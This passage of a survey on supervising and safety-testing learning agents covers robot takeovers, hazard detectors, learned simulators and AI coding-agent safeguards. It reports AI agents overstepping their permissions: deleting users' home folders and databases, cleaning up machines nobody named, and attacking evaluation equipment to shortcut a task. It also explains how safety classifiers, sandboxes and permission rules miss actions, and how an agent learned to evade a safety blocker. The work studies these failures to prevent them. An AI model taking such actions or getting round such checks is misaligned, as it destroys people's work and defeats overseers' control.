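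Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected 11,162 recordings of people taking over from the driving system in cars in Chinese cities. Some drivers had reacted too late, and others had taken over when the system's plan was reasonable. A system that imitates them learns to brake late or abandon good manoeuvres.

Ren and colleagues therefore generated alternatives to each recorded path. Some started the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others varied the system's own plans. If the ledge robot's driver brakes at 7 m, which is too late at 4 m/s, correcting half a second earlier starts the braking at 5 m, which is early enough. A second network scored the alternatives. It was trained on expert driving and on takeovers, with the path leading up to a takeover treated as suspect. In the six seconds before each takeover, the best alternative replaced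 the recorded path if its score was clearly higher.

They tested the results on 587 difficult scenes rebuilt from recordings.

| Driving system | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As deployed | 70.9% |
| Trained to imitate the recorded drives | 75.3% |
| Trained on the improved paths | 81.6% |

In these scenes, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test could not measure how real traffic would respond to the new driving. Nearly one in five scenes still ended in failure.

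*GAINS* (2026) also deals with inconsistent overseers, but by making the agent more cautious. It estimates a range of outcomes for each action instead of an average, and chooses actions based on the bad end of that range. It reports less unsafe exploration than earlier methods, both in simulation and on two real robots.

Other researchers use a program for most interventions. In Lin, Deng and colleagues' *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robot arm learned five real tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A scheduling program chose among the learning policy, a movement back towards a demonstrated path, and a hand-structured routine for the task. From time to time, the program ran the policy alone to measure how much help the policy still needed.

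| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, where a person makes the corrections | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

The robot still needed automatic or human interventions on 56 percent of steps. The 0.8 percent figure also does not measure how long somebody had to pay attention. A person could still take over at any time for safety, and did so mainly early in training, when the policy might enter unsafe states. Lin and colleagues' results show that a program can take over routine corrections. They measured task success and human control but did not count accidents, so their results do not show that a program can replace the person who guards against harm.

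### Too fast, too rare or too late

Saunders and colleagues could slow down an Atari game for their overseer, which isn't possible with real traffic. If an overseer took 0.8 seconds per decision, as in Pong, they would have to start deciding by the 2.8 m mark when the ledge robot was moving at 4 m/s. Developers can slow down many computer tasks, but the agent may then learn too slowly to be useful.

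As the agent improves, the overseer's job becomes more monotonous, but a single lapse can still let an accident through. At the start of the Pong experiment, the overseer had something to block about every two minutes. With ρ at 100,000, the overseer would wait 22 hours between blocks. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, name fatigue, slow reactions and high costs as the reasons human supervision limits the training of real robots. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), on self-driving cars, likewise reports that continuous oversight places heavy demands on operators.

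**Dangers that build up early.** Saunders and colleagues tested only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the agent can still prevent at the last moment. Their overseers needed no skill at the games, because they only had to recognise that one was about to happen. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

Xu, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of danger using a simulated puck that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. Their version of Saunders and colleagues' scheme protected the puck when it could stop at once, but not when it needed about a dozen steps to stop from full speed.

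They solved this by combining the detector with a learned dynamics model. Before each action, the program uses the model to predict the next several steps, and the detector checks each predicted state. If any state looks dangerous, the program blocks the action and plans a safer course. With this change, both pucks had almost no accidents.

As with ReQueST, the labels only had to mark the failure itself, but the program had to look far enough ahead for the agent to avoid it. In the puck tasks, looking further ahead than that added little safety and took more computation.

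## Software agents: commands that cannot be undone

An agent that works on a computer can do serious harm with a single command. In a language-model agent, the model writes a command, a program runs it, and the output is added to the text the model uses to write its next command. Such agents edit files, run programs, send messages and buy things. In one respect they are easier to oversee than robots, because most commands can wait while a person or a program checks them.

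The failure set for such an agent includes lost data, leaked secrets and irreversible payments. Deleting a file does little harm if there is a backup, and the owner of a leaked password can change it, but nobody can recall a leaked customer list. The ledge robot crosses its boundary some metres before it falls. Deleting a file without a backup takes the agent from a safe state to a failure in one step, so it can only be prevented before the command runs.

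### The boundary depends on permission

The same command can be routine or disastrous, depending on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents with Claude Code, its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The command would have been correct if the user had named the branches on the server.

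Whether an action is safe therefore depends on what the user has asked for and allowed, as well as on the condition of the computer. The agent's state has to include those requests and permissions, just as the ledge robot's state has to include its speed.

Permission for one action also doesn't extend to similar ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find machines with those names, so it ran its clean-up on three others without asking, stopping active processes and removing working folders. It later reported that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost.

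For robots, learning what an action will do is usually harder than learning which outcomes are harmful. For software agents, the reverse is often true. For example, any programmer can tell that a command will delete a branch, but only the user can say whether that branch should be deleted.

### The deletions of July 2026

In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, had destroyed their data. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) lists several cases. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, lost nearly every file on a Mac during a clean-up task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a live production database after the agent ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had requested. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the deletions as an AI incident rather than a hazard because the harm had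 already happened.

The news site The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation for the lost files. The model tried to reuse $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, for a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. OpenAI said this happened in "a handful" of cases.

OpenAI's system card had already reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. According to Vaughan, every reported deletion happened in "Full Access" mode, without a sandbox to limit what commands could do to the disk. This doesn't measure how well sandboxes protect users, because nobody has published how many people work in each mode.

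In response, OpenAI revised its documentation, steered users towards safer modes and added safeguards. According to the site 0dev, the safeguards included an instruction not to reuse system variables, stricter automatic checks on deletion commands and further reinforcement learning.

### Sandboxes and written rules

A sandbox restricts which parts of a computer an agent's commands can affect. It works like a hazard model that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the default sandbox for Codex, the company's coding agent, in which commands have no network access and can change files only in the current project. A command to delete the home folder would fail if the project were in a subfolder, regardless of why the model issued it.

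A sandbox does not protect the files inside it, so the agent can still delete a user's unfinished work. The sandbox also blocks harmless actions, such as downloading a missing software library. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Some users avoid this work by giving the agent full access.

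Permission rules are a more flexible kind of hazard model. The user lists which commands the agent may always run, which it must ask about and which it may never run. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules before any automatic judgement of the command.

Such rules are weak because they match a command's wording, which may reveal little about its effect. A rule that allows Python programs also allows one that deletes every file the user owns. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5 percent allowed every command and another 43 percent allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

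### Asking the user

An agent can find out whether a user permits a command by asking. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users by default, and they approved 97 percent of the requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code submitted for approval, so they did object when they had something substantial to judge.

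Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure their attention directly. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automatic classifier.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
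| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6 percent, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if overseeing a careful agent is monotonous.

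The testers, however, had little to lose in a test environment, and a developer guarding a real database might read more carefully. Anthropic's data from real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have done different work.

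### A classifier in the user's place

The classifier is part of "auto mode", which handles each action as follows.

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project, which the user can review later.
2. For other actions, a language model gives a quick yes-or-no answer on whether to block, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is yes, the model considers the case again, this time with written reasoning, and makes the final decision.
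4. The agent receives the reason for any block and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to turn to the user.

Auto mode uses a classifier in place of a live overseer and gives it a written hazard model. The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside, and a list of places the user trusts. By default, this list contains only the current code repository.

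The classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad command look acceptable. When Anthropic tested a version without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic tested the quick first answer alone and then the complete procedure.

| Test | Quick answer only | Complete procedure |
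|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the complete procedure would raise about 48 alarms in 10,000 actions, of which 8 would be real. Each false alarm usually leads to only one retry. The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it corresponds to about nine actions.

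In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it interpreted "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

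BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that focused on such vague permission. Its 128 scenarios were based on four tasks, such as deleting branches and cancelling jobs, and varied in how specific the request was, how much the action could damage and how risky it was. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81 percent) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20 percent).

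The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows those kinds of action without checking. Among the dangerous actions that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70 percent. The labels may account for part of the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent. A language model labelled which actions were dangerous, with some human checks, and people can reasonably disagree about what a vague request permits. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

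### Runs labelled safe or unsafe

Fifty-two actions are too few to train a detector, so researchers have assembled larger collections of recorded runs. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes one called R-Judge, with 569 records covering 27 kinds of risk. Each record has a label for the whole run.

A good label depends on what the agent did as well as what it read. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), researchers ran agents on office tasks and planted an attacker's instructions in the data that the tools returned. They labelled a run unsafe if the agent carried out those instructions, which a program could check, and safe if the agent ignored them. Both kinds of run contained the same text, so a detector that only looks for suspicious wording could not tell them apart.

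*DreamGuard* (2026) uses a more precise label, the "first hazard step", which is the earliest proposed action that would cause concrete harm if it ran. An action that only looked suspicious did not count. Where reliable labels were missing, a language model suggested the step, two people reviewed it independently, and the researchers resolved any disagreements. The researchers left a run out of their timing tests if the record did not clearly show where the danger began.

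Labelling every step takes more work, but automatic rules can do most of it. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which aims to predict violations before they occur, uses 357 recorded runs with 2,947 steps. Fixed rules labelled 85 percent of the steps and a language model labelled the rest. The rules were based on which tool the agent used and how sensitive the files were. They did not cover the content, so they could not detect, for instance, whether the agent had removed confidential details from an email before sending it.

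Detectors still make many errors on such data. According to *DriftNet* (2026), even leading language models reach an F1 score of only 76.7 percent when they classify whole runs. F1 combines the share of unsafe runs that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. If the two shares are equal, the detector misses about 23 of every 100 unsafe runs, and about 23 of every 100 alarms are false.

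Distribution shift is one reason detectors miss unsafe runs. *BraveGuard* (2026) reports that detectors designed for prompts and conversations often caught very few unsafe runs when an agent operated a computer. Training them on generated computer-use runs substantially reduced the misses.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes treating runs as examples of safe behaviour if a cautious detector has confidently cleared them, then looking for similar runs among the alarms to find the false ones. This needs no new labels for the alarms, but the cleared runs may be easy cases that have little in common with the safe runs that set off alarms.

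### Checking what a command would do

A program can also learn from recorded runs to predict a command's effects. *DreamGuard* uses a world model to judge each step before the agent takes it, just as the robot filters used predicted camera images.

On a computer, a program can often look up the relevant facts instead of predicting them. Anthropic's classifier now receives a list of uncommitted changes before a command that might discard them. Auto mode also checks whether a destination is public or private before code leaves the machine. An upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one, and the command's wording may not show which kind of destination it is.

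Auto mode stopped one such upload at Anthropic, where an agent had failed to save a report to an internal drive and so tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another case, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs on hundreds of chips.

For testing, OpenAI uses a simulator that predicts the output of commands, so that an agent can continue a recorded session without touching real systems. The simulator is a language model with access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, and a database of past commands and responses. To check its realism, OpenAI showed another model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated session 42 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

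### Harmful behaviour during training

OpenAI trained its Codex models partly by trial and error on coding tasks. In these practice runs, it found that a model became more likely to attempt actions that destroyed data when it came across edits the user had made while it was working. People know that an agent should not undo a colleague's work, but a reward for finishing the task does not reflect this.

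When OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits during the practice runs. The agent earned a reward if it left those edits alone. OpenAI also instructed Codex to clarify such conflicts with the user before continuing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives four successive models' scores on two tests, where 1 is the best score. In the first, the agent had to do its task without destroying the user's changes. In the second, it had to undo its own changes after a long session while keeping the user's.

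| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Kept user's work while undoing its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The training improved GPT-5.3-Codex's performance on the first test, which closely resembled the training, but the model did worse than its predecessor on the second. OpenAI later trained its agents on the second kind of task too, with simulated user work to protect. GPT-5.5 did much better on the second test, but its score of 0.57 is still poor because any failure may destroy someone's work.

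For GPT-5.6, OpenAI dropped the extra cautionary instructions it had given earlier models and relied on training alone. In a new round of the first test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. On a measure that also required the agent to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. As OpenAI describes them, both tests concern a user's changes within the task's own files, so neither covers the mistake behind the lost home folders.

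### Tests before release

Developers have since built broader tests. To test Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic used a simulated live system. The agent takes over a half-finished task that is difficult to complete without side effects, and it works under time pressure with nobody to ask. Another model generates the results of the agent's commands, so they cannot damage a real system.

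An agent can fail this test by taking a destructive action or by giving up too early. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3 percent of cases and ineffective in another 0.5 percent.

Anthropic also took real sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that action and let the models being tested continue from there. Mythos Preview was less destructive than the older Claude Opus 4.6, and both repeated the mistake less than half the time. The size of the gap depended heavily on which model had produced the original session. In June, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal.

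OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of harm. The agent worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management programs. The tasks were deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused files and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions on when the agent must ask the user. Users get the policy by default.

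| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The written policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions. It had much less effect on Astra, which made few such transactions even without it, and it did not reduce Astra's data leaks. OpenAI had trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow such a policy, so the scores partly measure how well that training worked. Destructive actions were the rarest of these harms, even for Sol, the model responsible for the July deletions. A developer who tested only for lost data would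 have missed most of the harm in these tasks.

OpenAI used simulated tools to replay more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff and see how Astra might behave in ordinary work. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about 53 percent less often for Astra than for Sol. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

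Testing can put real systems at risk. According to OpenAI, difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, were central to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then introduced strict controls on training and evaluation. It also built a test in which an agent given a very hard hacking problem can take a shortcut by attacking the equipment that runs the test. Without its usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did, but OpenAI notes that the test involved only two planted services and is limited evidence about other tasks.

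Results on permission remain mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models did. But it accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. A test in which every permission is genuine would not reveal this weakness.

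## Testing before deployment: what each source can show

A boundary test checks whether a detector, hazard model or safety filter classifies states correctly. An agent test checks whether the complete agent, with its policy, sensors and filter working together, stays in the safe set. For the ledge robot, a boundary test gives the filter combinations of position and speed, such as 6.5 m and 4 m/s, and compares its decisions with the correct ones. An agent test lets the robot drive and counts how often it crosses the boundary.

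An agent can pass its test even if the filter is wrong. Suppose the filter puts the boundary for 4 m/s at 7 m when it should be at 6 m, but the policy always brakes at 4 m. The robot never crosses the boundary, so nobody notices the error until a developer installs a policy that brakes later. A boundary test would find the error by checking any state between 6 m and 7 m.

A detector can also do well on held-out examples and then fail with a real agent. In the Road Runner experiment of Saunders and colleagues, an agent could earn more points by losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeated the first level instead of moving on to the harder second one. The first version of their Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent learned instead to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait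 there for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker failed to stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. When getting past the detector brings more reward, an agent that learns by trial and error is in effect searching for the detector's mistakes.

### How many clean trials are enough

If an agent fails in a fraction p of trials, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5 percent. For small p, the upper limit is about

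p = 3/n

because e⁻³ is about 0.05. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials.

The same calculation applies to a detector's misses, with hazards in place of trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs the detector to catch 299 hazards out of 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Allowing one miss raises the number of hazards needed to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The tester has to choose the number of hazards beforehand, because adding more after each miss until the result looks good lowers the confidence below 95 percent.

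A detector needs a miss rate well below the 1 percent limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is 0.5 percent, it catches all 299 hazards, and so passes, only 22 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent, it passes 74 percent of the time.

These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the agent will work. A camera's 299 pictures of one fall count as one example of a hazard. Likewise, 30,000 simulated runs with the same start and speed and no randomness count as one trial. Each kind of hazard also needs its own 299 examples, because a good average can hide a high miss rate for a rare kind, as it did for the movable block in the maze experiment.

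A tester has to know how often hazards occur to turn a miss rate into a failure rate. If one observation in 100,000 is hazardous and the detector misses 1 percent of the hazards, one observation in 10 million is an undetected hazard. An agent that makes ten decisions a second would encounter an undetected hazard about every 12 days of continuous operation.

### The cost of 299 hazards

In the Pong experiment, live watching took roughly 0.8 seconds per observation, and hazards occurred roughly once in 166 observations for a new agent and once in 100,000 for a careful one. For generated hazards, Rahtz and colleagues report that a contractor took about 90 seconds to draw the reward curve for one short clip.

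| How the tester gets 299 hazards | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a careful agent | 299 × 100,000 × 0.8 s | 277 days, day and night |
| Watching an untrained agent | 299 × 166 × 0.8 s | 11 hours |
| Labelling generated hazards | 299 × 90 s | 7.5 hours |

This comparison is only illustrative, because the figures come from different tasks. A yes-or-no label should take less time than a curve, but the 7.5 hours leave out the 160 hours contractors spent recording the arena so that a world model could generate the clips. With those hours included, generated hazards still take about a fortieth of the time needed to watch a careful agent.

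Tests on generated hazards are useful only if those hazards resemble real ones. If the world model never simulates the ledge robot's wheels slipping, a detector may catch all 299 generated hazards and still miss every real skid. The calculated upper bound on the miss rate would then apply only to hazards the world model generates.

Watching an untrained agent also takes fairly little effort, but it reveals the hazards that reckless behaviour produces. A trained agent may get into trouble in other ways, as the one in Road Runner did.

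### Which source for which test

| | Hazard model | Recorded hazards with labels | Generated hazards with labels | Live overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available before the agent acts? | Yes, once engineers have measured the system | Only if somebody has recorded or staged hazards | Yes, once somebody has trained a world model | No, the agent has to run |
| Cost per hazard | Almost none | Low for labelling, often high for staging | About a minute of labelling, plus a share of the world model | About 22 hours of watching if one observation in 100,000 is hazardous |
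| Rare hazards | All those in the model | Few, unless staged | Those that the world model can produce | Hardly any |
| Needs a simulator? | Only for the agent test | No | Yes | No |
| Independent of the training data? | Only if engineers measure again | Yes, if kept separate | Only with a separate world model | Yes, if the overseer did not label the training data |

A hazard model's main advantage is that it covers every state, even those the robot would rarely visit, so it is the practical choice for hazards that sensors can measure. But if the model's braking figure is wrong, the filter may use the same wrong figure, so somebody has to take fresh measurements for the test.

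Labelled hazards can test a detector for dangers that people recognise but can't define, such as a bag about to spill. Once a team has collected 299 hazards, it can reuse them to test the next version of the detector in minutes. But if developers keep choosing whichever version does best on the same 299, the set gradually becomes training data, so they have to hold back a fresh set for the final test. Recorded hazards are practical when failures are easy to stage. Generated hazards are practical when staging would be dangerous and a check with props shows that the generated ones look right.

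A test programme should include a live overseer, because no other source covers the real agent in its real surroundings, including hazards that nobody thought of beforehand. But an overseer cannot measure a low failure rate in any reasonable time, and the test exposes people and equipment to danger. Live oversight is practical as a late stage of testing, in settings slow enough for the overseer to prevent harm.

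For most robots, then, the boundary test has to rely on a hazard model or labelled hazards. The agent test has to rely mostly on a simulator, because thirty thousand real runs of two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, not counting the time between runs. How useful an agent test is therefore depends on how well the simulator predicts reality.

### Robot policies in learned simulators

World models that generate video are now good enough to simulate a robot's surroundings. The policy chooses an action based on generated camera images, and the world model generates the next images. This repeats until a person or program judges whether the policy has completed the task. Researchers then compare these results with those from real trials. They usually report the correlation, which is 1 if the predicted results rise exactly in line with the real ones and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

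*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The researchers also edited scenes to add a coloured cloth, soft toys or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then rebuilt them with real items. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least and the unfamiliar object most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

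Other teams report similar agreement. Using an automatic judge, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.989 with real evaluations in *RoboWorld*. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports a strong correlation on all four tasks tested, each with 20 starting positions, though the simulator's scores were slightly too high on three. However, the starting positions came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that such agreement depends on the policies tested. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an error in the simulation.

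A safety test has to show whether a policy is good enough, and even a good ranking shows only that it is better than another. World models' common tendency to predict success is a serious problem here. *MiraBench* (2026) gives the example of a robot that failed to lift a milk carton. The world model, which had learned mostly from successful attempts, generated a clean, convincing lift even though its instructions described the failure.

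This optimism helps weak policies most. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two world models overestimated success especially for less capable versions of a policy, which made the versions look more alike than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) gives a formula for a similar error in its baseline:

predicted success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

A policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time would score 91 percent, but one that succeeds 10 percent of the time would score 18 percent. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Both papers took the true success rates from a conventional simulator, so the errors could be larger when measured against a real robot.

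Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested something closer to a boundary. They used a conventional simulator to look for pairs of similar scenes that differed only in an object's position, orientation or size, but between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 such pairs for one set of tasks and ran the same policies on them in seven world models.

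In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the world model underestimated the change. In one pair, turning a bottle a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Two world models predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted that the policy would do better. For changes in orientation, the best of the seven identified the harder scene in only 59 percent of cases. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the runs in the conventional simulator, the results agreed 95 percent of the time, so chance doesn't explain the errors.

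The world models also misidentified the cause of failure. In a task that required sorting blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66 percent of runs and failed while placing a block in 16 percent. One world model predicted 6 and 46 percent. A developer who trusted it would have tried to improve placing when the policy failed more often at grasping.

The best world model in this study had a correlation of about 0.6 with the true success rates, far below the 0.989 for *RoboWorld*. Part of the difference may come from the policies tested, because policies that differ a lot are easier to rank. Zhang and colleagues compared five policies within each task, three of which were the same model trained on different amounts of data.

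A world model can also wrongly predict failure, so validation has to include successful actions. In one group of tasks, Xu and colleagues found that their model misclassified only 2.5 percent of failed actions as successes, but it also misclassified 99.4 percent of successful actions as failures. In the tasks where extra training on failures worked best, false alarms on successful actions still rose from 31 to 38 percent.

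The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also recommends counting how often the simulator predicts impossible events, such as objects passing through each other, and searching for policies that score well by exploiting its errors. On the present evidence, learned simulators are useful for choosing between policies and for finding dangerous situations worth rebuilding with props, but they are not accurate enough to certify a failure rate or locate a boundary.

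### Tests that count damage

Conventional simulators calculate forces and collisions from physical formulas, but many of them ignore the harm these would do. A simulated robot can slam a cupboard door, break it and still pass. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, added a way to measure damage to two existing simulators. Every object starts with a health of 100. At each step, the program subtracts damage from excessive force, heat or cold, or contact with liquid. For force, the damage is

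d = Λ · max(load − threshold, 0)

The threshold is the load an object can bear, and Λ determines how quickly damage builds up beyond that. An egg has a low threshold and a high Λ.

Balaji and colleagues then tested GR00T, a robot policy from NVIDIA, without training it further on the tasks. A run counted as safe only if the robot completed the task without any damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
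|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a cupboard door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Light a wood fire | 60% | 0% |

An ordinary benchmark would have recorded only the first column. The second column is strict because it counts a scratch the same as a breakage. But the average health of the objects in the microwave task was only 34, so much of the damage was not trivial.

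The damage score also helped in training. Balaji and colleagues trained two policies in the simulator, one on ordinary demonstrations and the other only on demonstrations with little or no damage. They then tested both on a real robot arm, which had to put a cereal box on a shelf near fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations behaved unsafely in 75 percent of 20 trials, compared with 15 percent for the other. With so few trials, the second policy's true rate could still be as high as 34 percent.

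Avoiding simulated damage reduced real accidents, but this result doesn't show how accurately the simulator predicts damage in a particular trial, because a real bottle has no health score to compare with the simulated one. People also have to set the damage thresholds for each object, and a simulated egg given a billiard ball's thresholds would survive impacts that would break a real egg.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

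A biased simulator can still save real trials if testers measure its bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran some trials both on a real robot and in a conventional simulator, and many more in the simulator alone. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real success rate is

average of the simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

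Suppose the ledge robot stops safely in 97 percent of 1,000 simulated runs. Testers then carry out 60 more runs, each both in the simulator and on the real floor. The robot stops safely in 97 percent of these runs in the simulator and 92 percent on the real floor. The estimated rate of safe stops on the real floor is therefore 92 percent. The 1,000 simulated runs make this estimate more precise only if the simulated robot tends to fail in the same runs as the real one.

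With 60 paired trials, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 percent for one policy, where the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and by more than 20 percent for another, where it was 0.59. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of the second policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method did not reduce the number of real trials needed. The simulated scores separated hard positions from easy ones but did not predict the small differences among the easy ones.

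Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for the benefit. With n paired trials and k trials in the simulator alone, the variance of the estimate shrinks by the factor

1 − ρ² · k/(n + k)

where ρ is the correlation. If k is much larger than n, a correlation of 0.9 removes about 81 percent of the variance, and one of 0.5 removes about 25 percent.

One test of this method measured a self-driving car's distance from the nearest other vehicle at intersections. The correlation between simulated and real distances was above 0.99, and 138 real scenes plus 781 simulated ones gave as precise an average as 807 real scenes would have. The simulator had rebuilt these scenes from recordings of real drives, which probably explains much of the agreement. For a four-legged robot, whose simulator was not built from recordings, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulated trials were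 almost useless. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62.

Both methods estimate averages, which may not reveal rare accidents. A car can keep a comfortable average distance and still hit something once in 10,000 intersections. Luo and colleagues say developers have to test rare events and known failure modes separately.

Self-driving car companies have long combined simulation with human oversight. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat who could take over. Even this distance is short for measuring the rarest accidents. Twenty million miles without a fatal crash would show only that such crashes happen less than once in about 6.7 million miles. Showing a rate below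 one in 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

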